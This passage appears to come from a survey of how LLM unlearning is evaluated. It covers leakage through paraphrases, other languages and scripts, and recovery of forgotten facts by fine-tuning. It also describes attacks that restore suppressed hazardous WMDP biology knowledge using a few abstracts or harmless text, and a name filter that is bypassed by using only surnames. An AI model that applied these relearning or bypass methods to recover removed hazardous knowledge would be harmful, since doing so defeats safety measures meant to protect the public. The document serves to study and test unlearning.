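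On WMDP's biology questions, the RMU model leaked more as the number of samples grew, both in multiple choice and in free text. The multiple-choice result is hard to assess, because a model choosing letters at random would have a 90% chance of picking the correct one at least once in eight draws. The NPO model stayed at 26% throughout, but this did not indicate careful forgetting. When the researchers added a fifth option for admitting ignorance, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-text answers were gibberish.

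RULE samples replies from the model during unlearning, adds those that reveal the answer to the forget set, and trains again. This brought leakage to 4.1% after 128 samples, with no loss on the retained authors. That is an impressive defence against this attack, but it looks odd as forgetting. The retain model, which was never trained on the forgotten authors, still gives the right fact sometimes and scores 62.2%, while RULE's model almost never does. If RULE's model avoids the true answer while still giving false ones, it fails Deeb and Roger's criterion. Leak@$k$ doesn't distinguish this behaviour from refusing or writing nonsense about these authors, which would score equally low.

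## Does forgetting hold in other wordings and languages?

Ordinary users can expose incomplete unlearning without attacking the model, because they ask about the forgotten material in words and languages that the unlearning data left out. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between the unlearning data and users' questions a distribution shift.

One fact from TOFU shows how many forms it can take. According to the benchmark, Al-Kuwaiti won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. TOFU asks, "What special recognition or awards has Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti received for his writing?" The same fact also answers, or helps to answer, all of these questions:

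| Shift | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Tell me which literary prize Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti won. |
| Shortened name | Did Al-Kuwaiti ever win a prize? |
| Missing name | Which prize went to the Kuwaiti novelist whose father was a florist? |
| Reversed question | Which author from Kuwait City won the Prix Goncourt? |
| Multi-step question | In which country do the judges of Al-Kuwaiti's prize meet? |
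| Another language | Welchen Literaturpreis hat Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti gewonnen? |

Removal would make every one of these questions fail, except through a lucky guess, but suppression that depends on one wording probably wouldn't.

### Ordinary questions in English

In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) made only changes that a well-meaning user might make, in fluent English and on the benchmark's own topic. In their TOFU experiment, they joined two questions into one prompt, such as one about a forgotten author, Nikolai Abilov, and one about a retained author, Adwoa Ampomah. A retain model gives a made-up answer about Abilov and the right one about Ampomah.

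The unlearned models tended to treat both halves alike. One that had been trained to prefer refusals replied that it wasn't sure it could help, so it failed to give a fact it should have kept. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to spot questions about forgotten material. The classifier misclassified the pair as harmless, and the model answered with the name Abilov. Over the whole test, refusing both halves was the more common mistake. However, Thaker and colleagues scored only the half about retained authors, so their averages show damage to retained knowledge. The ECO example is the only evidence that a forgotten fact came back.

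They found a similar problem with RMU. In multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects, they replaced one wrong option per question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term frequent in the WMDP unlearning texts. This should make no difference, since the right answer is still there. The original model's accuracy generally rose a little, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by 28%, to near chance.

They also built a deliberately shallow solution to TOFU. A filter searches the question and the reply for a forgotten author's full name and, if it finds one, replaces the reply with an apology. On the largest forget set, the filter caught 399 of 400 question-answer pairs and missed one that contained only the author's last name. The model's weights still hold every fact. A user who writes only "Al-Kuwaiti" gets past the filter if the reply also leaves out the full name.

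Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested paraphrases more systematically, with 25 types of rewording. They measured the length-adjusted probability that an unlearned model assigns to the correct answer. For a question asking for the full name of an author born in Baku on a given date, this probability was 0.827 when the question began with "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began with "What is" and gave the date before the place. Both values are high for a fact the model was meant to forget, and the difference between them comes from wording alone. Rewordings that changed a modal verb, such as "could" or "would", left answers the most accessible in all three model families.

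There is much less evidence on multi-step questions, which Gupta and colleagues list as future work. Such questions are also harder to score, because a model that never learned about Al-Kuwaiti's prize might guess that its judges meet in France, while a model that remembers the prize might not know where they meet.

### Text further from the forget set

A tester can also look for text on which forgetting is likely to fail. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, generate such text automatically from the forget set and the original model. They first fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set. The original model then writes a continuation of each forget-set sentence, and they rewrite this continuation over several rounds. In each round, an optimiser changes the continuation to move its embedding (the average of the model's last-layer activations) away from those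 of the forget set. They then sample a paraphrase from a mixture of the two models' word probabilities, weighted towards the fine-tuned copy.

The finished sentence must pass three filters:

- Fine-tuning on the forget set raised its probability by more than it did for the lowest quarter of the forget set's own sentences.
- Its distance from its 100 nearest forget-set sentences is more than 1.5 times the typical distance within the forget set.
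- The original model finds it more probable than the lowest quarter of the forget set, which excludes gibberish.

The first filter is meant to show that a sentence depends on the forget set. The reasoning is that if learning the forget set makes a sentence more probable, forgetting the set should make that sentence less probable again. A hundred sentences are enough for a test.

Jia and colleagues used NPO and RMU to unlearn a fantasy novel, a set of toxic web comments and WMDP's biology material from three models with seven or eight billion parameters, producing 18 unlearned models. They used seven scores to compare each model's results on the forget set and on stress-test sentences derived from it, making 126 comparisons. They call a comparison inconsistent if the two means differ by more than half a standard deviation, and 61.1% of the comparisons were. A count of their published results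 shows that in 68 of the 77 inconsistent comparisons, the forget set looked more thoroughly forgotten than the derived sentences, so its scores overstated forgetting.

| Score | What it measures | Overstates forgetting (of 18) | Opposite result (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | how much of a sentence an optimised prompt can extract | 16 | 0 |
| Likelihood | probability of the sentence | 12 | 0 |
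| Min-K% | probability of its least likely tokens | 11 | 0 |
| Min-K%++ | the same, adjusted for the probabilities of other tokens | 10 | 0 |
| Orthogonalization | probability after undoing an estimate of the weight change | 8 | 1 |
| Logit lens | probability computed from an earlier layer | 7 | 0 |
| zlib ratio | probability relative to how well the text compresses | 4 | 8 |

The novel accounts for more than half of the overstated cases, with 38 in its 42 comparisons. The toxic comments and the biology material have 15 each. The gaps for the novel can be large. When the researchers removed it from Llama 3 with NPO, the mean likelihoods of the novel's sentences and the stress-test sentences were 2.13 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores followed normal curves of equal width, the average stress-test sentence would look less forgotten than about 98% of the novel's sentences.

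Surviving knowledge may not account for the whole of these gaps. Language models wrote the stress-test sentences, and models tend to assign high probability to such text. Six of the seven scores depend on the probability of the sentence, so part of each gap could have existed before unlearning. Comparison with a retain model would show how large that part is, but Jia and colleagues leave out scores that need one because of the computation required. For the novel, a retain model would have taken only modest computation, since the model had learned the novel through fine-tuning. They do show that the sentences are related to the forget set. In one check, 90% fell into topics dominated by the novel rather than by the retained books.

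In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 12 novels and their fan fiction, then unlearned one novel. Fan-fiction sentences further from the novel looked less forgotten. But a retain model trained on the fan fiction and not the novel would still contain a good deal of information about the novel's characters. That information can stay if the aim is to delete the influence of the novel alone. But a publisher may want everything derived from the novel removed, and a retain model trained on the fan fiction is then the wrong standard.

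### Unlearning in one language

Skow and colleagues built the broadest language test, which covers 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned models from the Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families on TOFU and other texts, using one language at a time and 27 languages in all. They then unlearned the forget set in the same language and asked about it in the others. Each original model had a matching retain model, so they could express what was left as a fraction of what the model had learned:

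$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{retain}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{retain}}}.$$

Here $p$ is the average probability of the correct answers. A value of 1 means no forgetting, and 0 means the unlearned model matches the retain model.

Comparing methods this way is fair only if they have forgotten equally in the source language, the language of the unlearning data. Otherwise, a method can seem to do little damage because it has barely started to forget, or seem to forget thoroughly in every language because it has wrecked the model. Skow and colleagues therefore save each model often during unlearning and use the first version that has closed 95% of the gap to the retain model on average over the source languages, and at least 90% in each. For example, if there is one source language, and the original model gives the correct answers a probability of 0.90 and the retain model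 0.10, they use the first version that lowers the probability to 0.14 or less.

The table shows the percentage of the gap that each method closed. "Training language" means the language in which the model learned and then unlearned the facts.

| | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in the training language | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.2 |
| Question in another language, answer in the training language | 91.0 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
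| Question and answer in another language | 81.8 | 110.5 | 63.5 |
| Share of other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0 | 71.1 | 18.0 |
| Left over in the worst language | 49.2 | 26.2 | 75.4 |

RMU matched the retain model in the training language, but it reached 90% removal in only 18% of the other languages. Forgetting spread much further with gradient difference, but it overshot. Its value of 110.5 means the correct answers became less probable than in a model that had never learned them, which also fails Deeb and Roger's criterion.

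The leftover percentages can make the leakage look larger than it is, because they are shares of the little that had reached the other languages. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the training language but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language. On these averages, the 36.5% that RMU left behind is a gain of about 0.03.

Forgetting could fail almost completely even where the knowledge carried over well. Skow and colleagues used Hindi questions written in Latin letters to unlearn facts, but kept the answers in the usual Hindi script. For a question about an invented author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to under 0.001. For the same question in Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The language and the fact were the same, so the unlearning must have been tied to the question's script.

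### What English-only unlearning reaches

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, varied the languages of learning and unlearning separately. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and taught it to Qwen2.5-7B in one language at a time. To make the model unlearn two of TOFU's fictional authors, they trained it to prefer "I don't know" replies. Their score, from 0 to 100, uses a separate model that judges whether the reply and the true answer imply each other. The table shows how unlearning in English affected facts the model had learned in each language.

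| Facts learned in | Score before | Score after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 |
| German | 90 | 49 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 |

English-only unlearning therefore had no measurable effect on facts learned in Chinese and left about half of those learned in German intact. Xiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared script and language family. Script seems to matter more here, since the model forgot at least as much in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses Latin letters, as in German.

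The Turkish result is also odd because the model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 in English before unlearning, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues explain this with a second test. A model that had learned the facts in English scored 11 on German questions, but 72 when they told it to answer the same questions in English. It could retrieve the answers from the German questions but failed to express them in German. A model can therefore score low in a second language while still having much of the knowledge being tested, even when nobody has tried to remove it.

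They also reversed much of the unlearning without further training. They trained a copy of the model to unlearn a different group of authors and computed the average change in its activations. Subtracting this change from the activations of the original unlearned model recovered more than half of the lost score in English, and up to about 90% in a Gemma model. They computed the change using only English questions about other authors, so it can't have supplied the missing facts. Subtracting it also restored answers in other languages. The researchers tuned the strength of the intervention on the forget set, so these figures are close to the most it can recover. Random changes of the same size had a much smaller effect.

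English-only unlearning can also cause language confusion, where a model answers in the wrong language. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this happened. A test that looks for the correct answer in the user's language could wrongly count this as forgetting.

### Choosing which languages to unlearn

Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language did more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing across languages. It would also require translating every deletion request many times. Their alternative, COVER, picks a few source languages to unlearn in and relies on the forgetting to transfer to the rest.

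COVER uses harmless questions to predict that transfer. For each pair of languages, it measures how similar the model's activations are for a question and its translation, then subtracts the similarity to the closest unrelated question. A large difference suggests that unlearning in one language will carry over to the other. COVER ranks a set of source languages higher when every remaining language has at least one good match in the set. The full version also uses a ranking model trained on 180 earlier unlearning results.

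Skow and colleagues tested COVER on models that had learned the facts in English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, with three of the six languages available for unlearning. In the other three, an average choice of source languages left 37% to 50% of the knowledge accessible. COVER reduced this leftover by 7.8% to 27.3%, but even in its best result about 27% of the knowledge stayed accessible. The ranking model added little, and for Aya and Qwen it selected the same languages as the simpler matching rule. In one Llama test, reusing the best languages from an earlier deletion request cut the leftover by 11 percentage points, while COVER cut it by 4. On real news articles with human translations, COVER reduced the leftover by at most 6.1%.

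The researchers also had a language model judge written answers, this time in English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. After unlearning with COVER's choices, 25% to 26% of answers across the six languages leaked the fact in full, compared with 27% to 29% for other choices. In one Qwen experiment, the leak rate was 34.4% over all six languages and 39.0% over the three without unlearning data, which implies about 30% even in the three source languages. Some of that 30% may be guesses, since the comparison gives no leak rate for a retain model. The stopping rule measures equal forgetting by probabilities, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped writing the answers.

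### How far should forgetting spread?

These tests count any knowledge that remains in another language as a failure, which is right if the aim is removal. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) also test whether a model can stop giving an answer in one language while still giving it in others. This can only be suppression, since the fact has to stay in the weights. They present it as a test of control over an intervention.

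One study taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recent facts from Wikipedia in ten languages, then unlearned them in one language at a time. Each forgotten fact is paired with a similar one that the model should keep. For example, facts about Hurricane Helene are paired with facts about Hurricane Milton, which struck in the same season. Every fact has four wordings in each language, so a single failed question doesn't count as forgetting.

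All six unlearning methods tended to forget incompletely when the aim was to forget in all ten languages, and to affect other languages when the aim was to forget in only one. Shao and colleagues also found that a model could keep nearly its original score on a general multilingual benchmark while losing many of the neighbouring facts. A method that forgets well in every language may therefore also be removing facts it should keep.

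### Why did one study find so little leakage?

Gupta and colleagues translated their 40 TOFU questions into seven languages and tested them on models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO, AltPO or RMU. Only 33 of 1,116 replies, or 2.95%, counted as leaks. German had the highest rate at 10%, followed by Spanish at 5%, French at 2.5% to 5% and Chinese at 2.5%. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. The translations seem sound, since all but one question passed a check in which they were translated back into English.

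The scoring is more doubtful. A reply counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L word overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3, a threshold that Gupta and colleagues did not check against human judgments. They say that they translated the questions but not whether they translated the reference answers. If the references stayed in English, the score would behave as follows (the replies are invented, and the references are TOFU's):

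| Reply | Correct? | Reference words matched | ROUGE-L recall | Counted as a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In German, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti won the Prix Goncourt | yes | 5 of 15 | 0.33 | yes |
| The same answer in Arabic script | yes | 0 of 15 | 0 | no |
| In German, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is a woman | no | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | yes |

The score could therefore miss every correct answer in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese script, and could give credit to a wrong German answer that repeats the author's name. Translated references would not necessarily fix this, because some ROUGE programs discard everything except Latin letters and digits, and Japanese is written without spaces between words. The zeros for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese are thus very weak evidence of forgetting.

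The positive results are doubtful too. Within each language tested (German, Spanish and Chinese), all four methods had exactly the same leak rate, even though adversarial English prompts had exposed different facts in each model. The multilingual leaks therefore more likely come from the questions and the scoring than from what each method left in the weights.

Low leakage would be unsurprising even with a perfect score, because the model had learned the facts in English. The Qwen model that Xiang and colleagues taught in English scored only 10 to 15 in the other four languages before any unlearning. Gupta and colleagues' choice of a three-billion-parameter Llama model probably lowered the rate further. In tests by Skow and colleagues, Llama models transferred the least knowledge to other languages. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct answer in those languages by 0.03 for Llama,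 compared with 0.14 for Aya. Gupta and colleagues give no multilingual score for their original model, so it is unclear whether unlearning lowered that score at all.

| | Gupta and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues | Skow and colleagues, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts learned in | English | English | six languages |
| Unlearned in | English | English | three of the six |
| Score | word overlap above 0.3 | agreement in meaning, 0 to 100 | full leak according to a judge |
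| Other languages, before unlearning | not given | 10 to 15 | not given |
| After unlearning | 2.95% | 4 to 10 | 25% to 26%, over all six languages |

The results are therefore compatible. A model that learned facts only in English may rarely output them in other languages, so unlearning has little to suppress there. If the model learned the same facts in several languages, it has more ways to output them. This is the more likely case for facts that appear in many languages on the web.

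The 2.95% is also an average over languages, but someone who wants a fact needs the model to give it in only one. Hwang and colleagues address this by measuring what share of the facts a model has forgotten in one language it still answers in another. Gupta and colleagues' published counts allow a rough version of this measure. SimNPO's model had four leaks in German, two each in Spanish and French, and one in Chinese. If all nine were genuine, between four and nine of the 40 facts (10% to 22.5%) leaked in at least one language.

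## Can further training bring the knowledge back?

Anyone who can fine-tune an unlearned model can test it for relearning by training it a little further and checking whether the forgotten answers return. The results are easy to misread because training a model on a forgotten fact also teaches it the fact again. If a tester fine-tunes a model on the sentence that Al-Kuwaiti won the Prix Goncourt, the model will name the prize afterwards whether or not any trace of the fact had survived unlearning.

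Some recent evaluations still train on the forget set itself. *BLADE* (2026) does this for one epoch on TOFU, and both its own unlearning method and a competing one do worse afterwards. A retain model would also have learned from this data, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the unlearned models recovered the knowledge or learned it again. Learning speed is more informative, because an unlearned model that learns faster than a retain model probably had a head start. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also retrains on TOFU's forgotten answers, but compares the results with a retain model. Models that had unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training regained the answers quickly. The paper's own method, DareU, resisted relearning better, though not as well as the retain model, which has to learn the answers from nothing.

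For knowledge from a model's original training, there is usually no retain model (one trained without that knowledge) to show how quickly a model would learn it for the first time. Relearning speed is therefore hard to interpret, especially since some methods specifically aim to slow fine-tuning. The better designs avoid this problem by keeping the tested answers out of the fine-tuning data.

### Retraining on some forgotten facts and testing others

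Deeb and Roger do this by splitting the forget set:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Divide them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$.
3. Make the model unlearn both groups.
4. Train the unlearned model on $T$ only.
5. Test it on $V$.

For example, $T$ might contain the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980, and $V$ the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. Knowing the first doesn't help anyone work out the second. But the same unlearning process acted on both, so if it only taught the model to hide such facts, training that undoes the hiding for Pac-Man may also undo it for Juan Carlos. If the model then answers 1975, that date must have come from somewhere other than $T$, most likely the weights.

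They built four datasets for this test:

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | dates of major events in the 20th century | original training |
| MMLU | exam questions in broad subject categories, with different categories in $T$ and $V$ | original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, without near-duplicates | original training |
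| Random Birthdays | invented names with random birth years | fine-tuning |

Each dataset has five parts of 157 questions. Four parts make up $T$ (628 questions) and the fifth is $V$. A filter cut WMDP from 3,260 questions to 785, because some of its questions are almost identical and retraining on one would reveal the answer to another. Most of the discarded questions probably would not have caused this problem.

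The main experiments used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on every incorrect answer. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions with four options. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and recorded the best accuracy over six epochs. They averaged over two choices of $V$, which leaves a margin of error of at most 5.5 percentage points. (Picking the best of many runs pushes scores up a little, for the original model as well as the unlearned one.)

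Their measure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

The original model gets the same retraining so that practice with the question format doesn't count as recovered knowledge. When unlearning reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three datasets of pretrained facts. Stronger unlearning didn't do much to prevent recovery. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining brought back most of the years the model was supposed to have forgotten.

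The recovery rate makes the result look slightly worse for unlearning than it is, because it gives credit for guessing. Suppose the unlearned model scores 72% after retraining and the original scores 80%. The recovery rate is $72/80 = 90\%$. Subtracting the chance level of 25% from both scores gives

$$\frac{72-25}{80-25} = \frac{47}{55} \approx 85\%.$$

The correction is larger when the original model is weaker. If the original model scores only 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 52.8%, and the corrected recovery rate is about 79%. Most of the knowledge is still there in either case.

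A second complication, which is harder to correct for, is that a model can infer a lost fact from facts it retains. Juan Carlos became king two days after General Franco died, so a model that had lost the date of the accession but retained the date of the death could still choose 1975. Historical facts are rarely as independent as the test requires, and without a retain model we can't tell how many answers a model could infer this way. Inference seems unlikely to explain most of an 88% recovery, though. The wrong options for Juan Carlos were 1971, 1973 and 1978, so a model would need a nearly exact date to choose correctly, and few events can be dated that closely from another.

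### Why invented birthdays stayed forgotten

On Random Birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate. Gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35%.

A recovery rate of 35% is close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get, so it isn't evidence that a third of them survived. When Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and retrained it on $T$, its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%. In a related experiment, a model fine-tuned on this kind of data reached 98%. If the original model here did about as well, the model that had never seen the birthdays would have a "recovery rate" of $31.2/98$, or 32%. A rate of 35% would correspond to an accuracy of 34.3%, which is only three points above 31.2% and within the margin of error. The test therefore found little or no remaining knowledge, though another attack might find more.

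Retraining did recover the information with an earlier version of the dataset, in which a few names appeared more than once with different birth years. A reviewer's question about duplicates exposed the mistake. After Deeb and Roger replaced the repeated names, most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. This would explain why a birthday from fine-tuning is easier to remove than a date from original training. The explanation is plausible because a well-known date appears in many documents and alongside many related facts, while an invented birthday appears only in a short run of similar sentences. Some of the difference between the datasets may also come from inference, since the birthdays have no equivalent of Franco's death from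 which they could be inferred. With only one fine-tuned dataset, the experiment can't separate these explanations. It is still a reason to be wary of TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning. A method could remove those facts and still fail on the pretrained knowledge that developers usually want to unlearn, so Deeb and Roger recommend testing on pretrained facts.

They also checked whether their test can find knowledge that is definitely there. They fine-tuned a model on birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so the first half learned everything. Then they froze the first half and ran gradient difference on the second. Since the unlearning couldn't change the layers that had learned the birthdays, it could only hide them. They used other birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to stop giving some people's birth years while still giving others'. After many attempts,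 they got a model with 35% accuracy on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on $T$ quickly raised the 35% to 83%.

The recovered birthdays were thus about as accessible as those the model was never supposed to forget. This makes the low recovery rates for ordinary gradient difference more meaningful, because the test did recover birthdays when they were hidden. But this was one artificial setup, and Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result carries over to more natural kinds of hiding.

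They also acknowledge other limits. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, retraining on $T$ might reveal nothing about $V$ even though all of it was still stored. The test takes a lot of compute because it needs many training runs. It also needs facts that are independent of one another, which rules out skills because there is no obvious way to divide an ability such as writing code into two unrelated halves. And a developer may not need to remove the information if it is hard enough to reach, although it is difficult to measure how hard is enough.

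### Relearning from harmless text

The attacker in this test already has four fifths of the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied what they call benign relearning, in which the attacker trains the model on only a small amount of related text that doesn't contain the answers.

In their TOFU experiment, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten authors. For each author, they let the attacker retrain the model on questions and answers that mentioned only one book, then tested whether it would name another. For Al-Kuwaiti, the book in the relearning text was *Promise by the Seine*. When asked for another of Al-Kuwaiti's novels, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of relearning, it correctly named *Le Petit Sultan*, which was not in the relearning text. After 48 steps, it answered "Promise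 by the River Algiers", a garbled version of the title that was. Longer relearning can therefore hide knowledge that shorter relearning reveals, and a tester who checks only the final model may miss it.

The attack recovered over 70% of the missing keywords when the unlearning had been light, and fewer when it had been heavy. As a control, Hu and colleagues took a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen TOFU and trained it on the same text. It named none of the missing books, while a model after 30 steps of unlearning named books for up to 40% of the authors. That is only four authors out of ten, but a model is unlikely to produce a title like *Le Petit Sultan* by guessing.

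In another experiment they made a Llama 2 model memorise and then unlearn passages from a Harry Potter novel. After they trained it on general facts about the main characters, it could again continue some passages word for word. Training on the same facts didn't help a model that hadn't memorised the passages. Its word overlap with the book was 0.145 before the training and 0.141 after.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether relearning restores hazardous knowledge. They collected public articles related to 15 WMDP questions, had GPT-4 write general background from them, and filtered out anything that answered a test question. GPT-4 then graded the models' written answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B model averaged 5.9. Three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO) lowered the average to between 1.0 and 1.7, and relearning raised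 it to between 5.1 and 5.2.

Some of the improvement in these grades may only reflect the return of readable prose, because the judge graded how well a reply answered the question and the unlearned models often wrote gibberish. Multiple-choice accuracy is better evidence. After gradient ascent it was 24.7%, which is chance. Relearning on relevant background in English raised it to 47.8%, and relearning on similar background in German raised it to 43.8%. Relearning on gibberish left it at 25.1%.

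With RMU, the two measures disagreed:

| Zephyr-7B | Multiple choice (%) | Written answers (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.8 | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9 | 1.89 |
| After relearning | 48.1 | 2.24 |
| After setting the altered layer to zero, then relearning | 40.3 | 4.84 |

Ordinary relearning restored most of the multiple-choice accuracy, but the model's written answers mostly repeated a single token. A tester who looked only at written answers would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. When Hu and colleagues erased the layer that RMU had corrupted before they began relearning, written answers became much better, but the model lost some of what it needed for the multiple-choice questions.

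Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) needed even less text in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, on which the original model scores 64.4%. They compared RMU and NPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard safety-training method that they used to make the model prefer refusals. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on five samples from the forget set or ten from the retain set, which covers general biology and doesn't overlap with the forget set.

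| Method | Before relearning | Five forget-set samples | Ten retain-set samples | Lost accuracy regained with the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 92% |
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 66% |

For RMU, the five forget-set samples were abstracts of research papers. After training on each abstract three times, for 15 updates in total, the model answered roughly 410 more questions correctly, which is more than five abstracts could contain answers to. Training on the ten retain-set samples worked nearly as well, a more striking result because the attacker needs no hazardous material.

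NPO held up best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But it also lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the NPO and DPO models relearned from multiple-choice questions and the RMU model from ordinary text. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models returned to full accuracy. That many biology questions could have taught the models something, or at least given them practice with the format. Łucki and colleagues don't report the original model's score after the same training, a comparison that Deeb and Roger's recovery rate includes.

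### Shared topic or shared wording?

Hu and colleagues used an artificial example to investigate why training on text without the answers can bring the answers back. They trained Llama 2 to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, and made it unlearn the lists. Then they retrained it on the beginnings of the lists, cut off at "Anthony". The model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again, although the new training never included "Mark". After 17 steps, this happened in every test when the original lists had contained the pair seven times, in 23% of tests when they had contained it three times, and in none when they had contained it once.

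Their explanation is that unlearning lowers the probability of each token in the forgotten text but doesn't break the links between tokens. Once training makes the start of the text likely again, the model produces the rest.

They concluded that relearning works better when the new text is more closely related to the forgotten text, but their results leave unclear what counts as "related". The form of the text seems to have mattered at least as much as the key word. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it in only 9%, no better than gibberish. Lists of English women's names that did not include "Anthony" restored it in 20%.

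Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They took a Llama 2 model trained on TOFU, made it unlearn ten authors, and then tried to recover the authors' full names. A typical target question asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They compared two relearning sets. The topical set has other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The syntactic set asks for the full names of different authors, such as one born in Taipei.

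To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they counted the single-character edits $d(s_1, s_2)$ needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}.$$

Turning "born in Baku" into "born in Oslo" takes four edits in twelve characters, so the similarity is 0.67. This measures spelling more than grammar, but it works well enough for sentences that follow a template. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the syntactic set and 0.23 for the topical set. One set of results shows how often the model gave the exact full name:

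| Relearning steps | Topical set | Syntactic set |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

A retain model scored 0% after training on either set, so neither set teaches the names in a way that lets a model answer the questions. Giving the retain model the same further training is the right comparison, as *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) shows. In its tests on models that store facts as links between entities, the retain model also regained forgotten facts after an update that contained none of them. A tester who compared the relearned model with a retain model that had not received the update would have mistaken this for a failure of unlearning.

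The zeros for the topical set are surprising, because its text contains the authors' names and often their birthplaces. The direction of the questions may partly explain them. The topical questions go from a name to a fact, while the target questions go from a fact to a name, and language models often can't reverse what they have learned. The experiment therefore changes direction as well as topic and wording. It is also small, with about one target question for each of ten authors.

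A further test supports this mechanism more strongly. Answers to the target questions tend to begin with the same stock phrase, "The full name of the author born in ... is", before giving the name. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning suppressed the stock phrase more than the name. When they supplied the phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name in about 90% of cases, without any relearning. So the model still had the names but could no longer begin the answer. Training on other authors' names restores the opening phrase, and the forgotten name then follows, just as "Mark" follows "Anthony".

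*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a more general explanation, in which training on one text changes the probability of another to the extent that the two depend on the weights in similar ways. Training can therefore make the forgotten answers more likely even when the training text doesn't contain them. Yoon and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since the syntactic set pushed the weights in a direction much closer to that of the target questions than the topical set did. But the theory applies only to knowledge learned in fine-tuning, because its assumptions don't hold for the original training.

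Yoon and colleagues also re-examined BLUR, a benchmark on which Hu and other researchers had found that relearning works better when the training texts are closer in topic to the forgotten material. The more relevant texts were also longer, so models trained on them had received more updates. Most of the advantage disappeared when Yoon and colleagues equalized the number of updates and used the best score during training instead of the last one. For Harry Potter questions, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter. This is a fair criticism of BLUR, but it supports the role of syntax less than they claim, because the similarity scores for the three Harry Potter texts were all between 0.18 and 0.19, a range too narrow to explain much.

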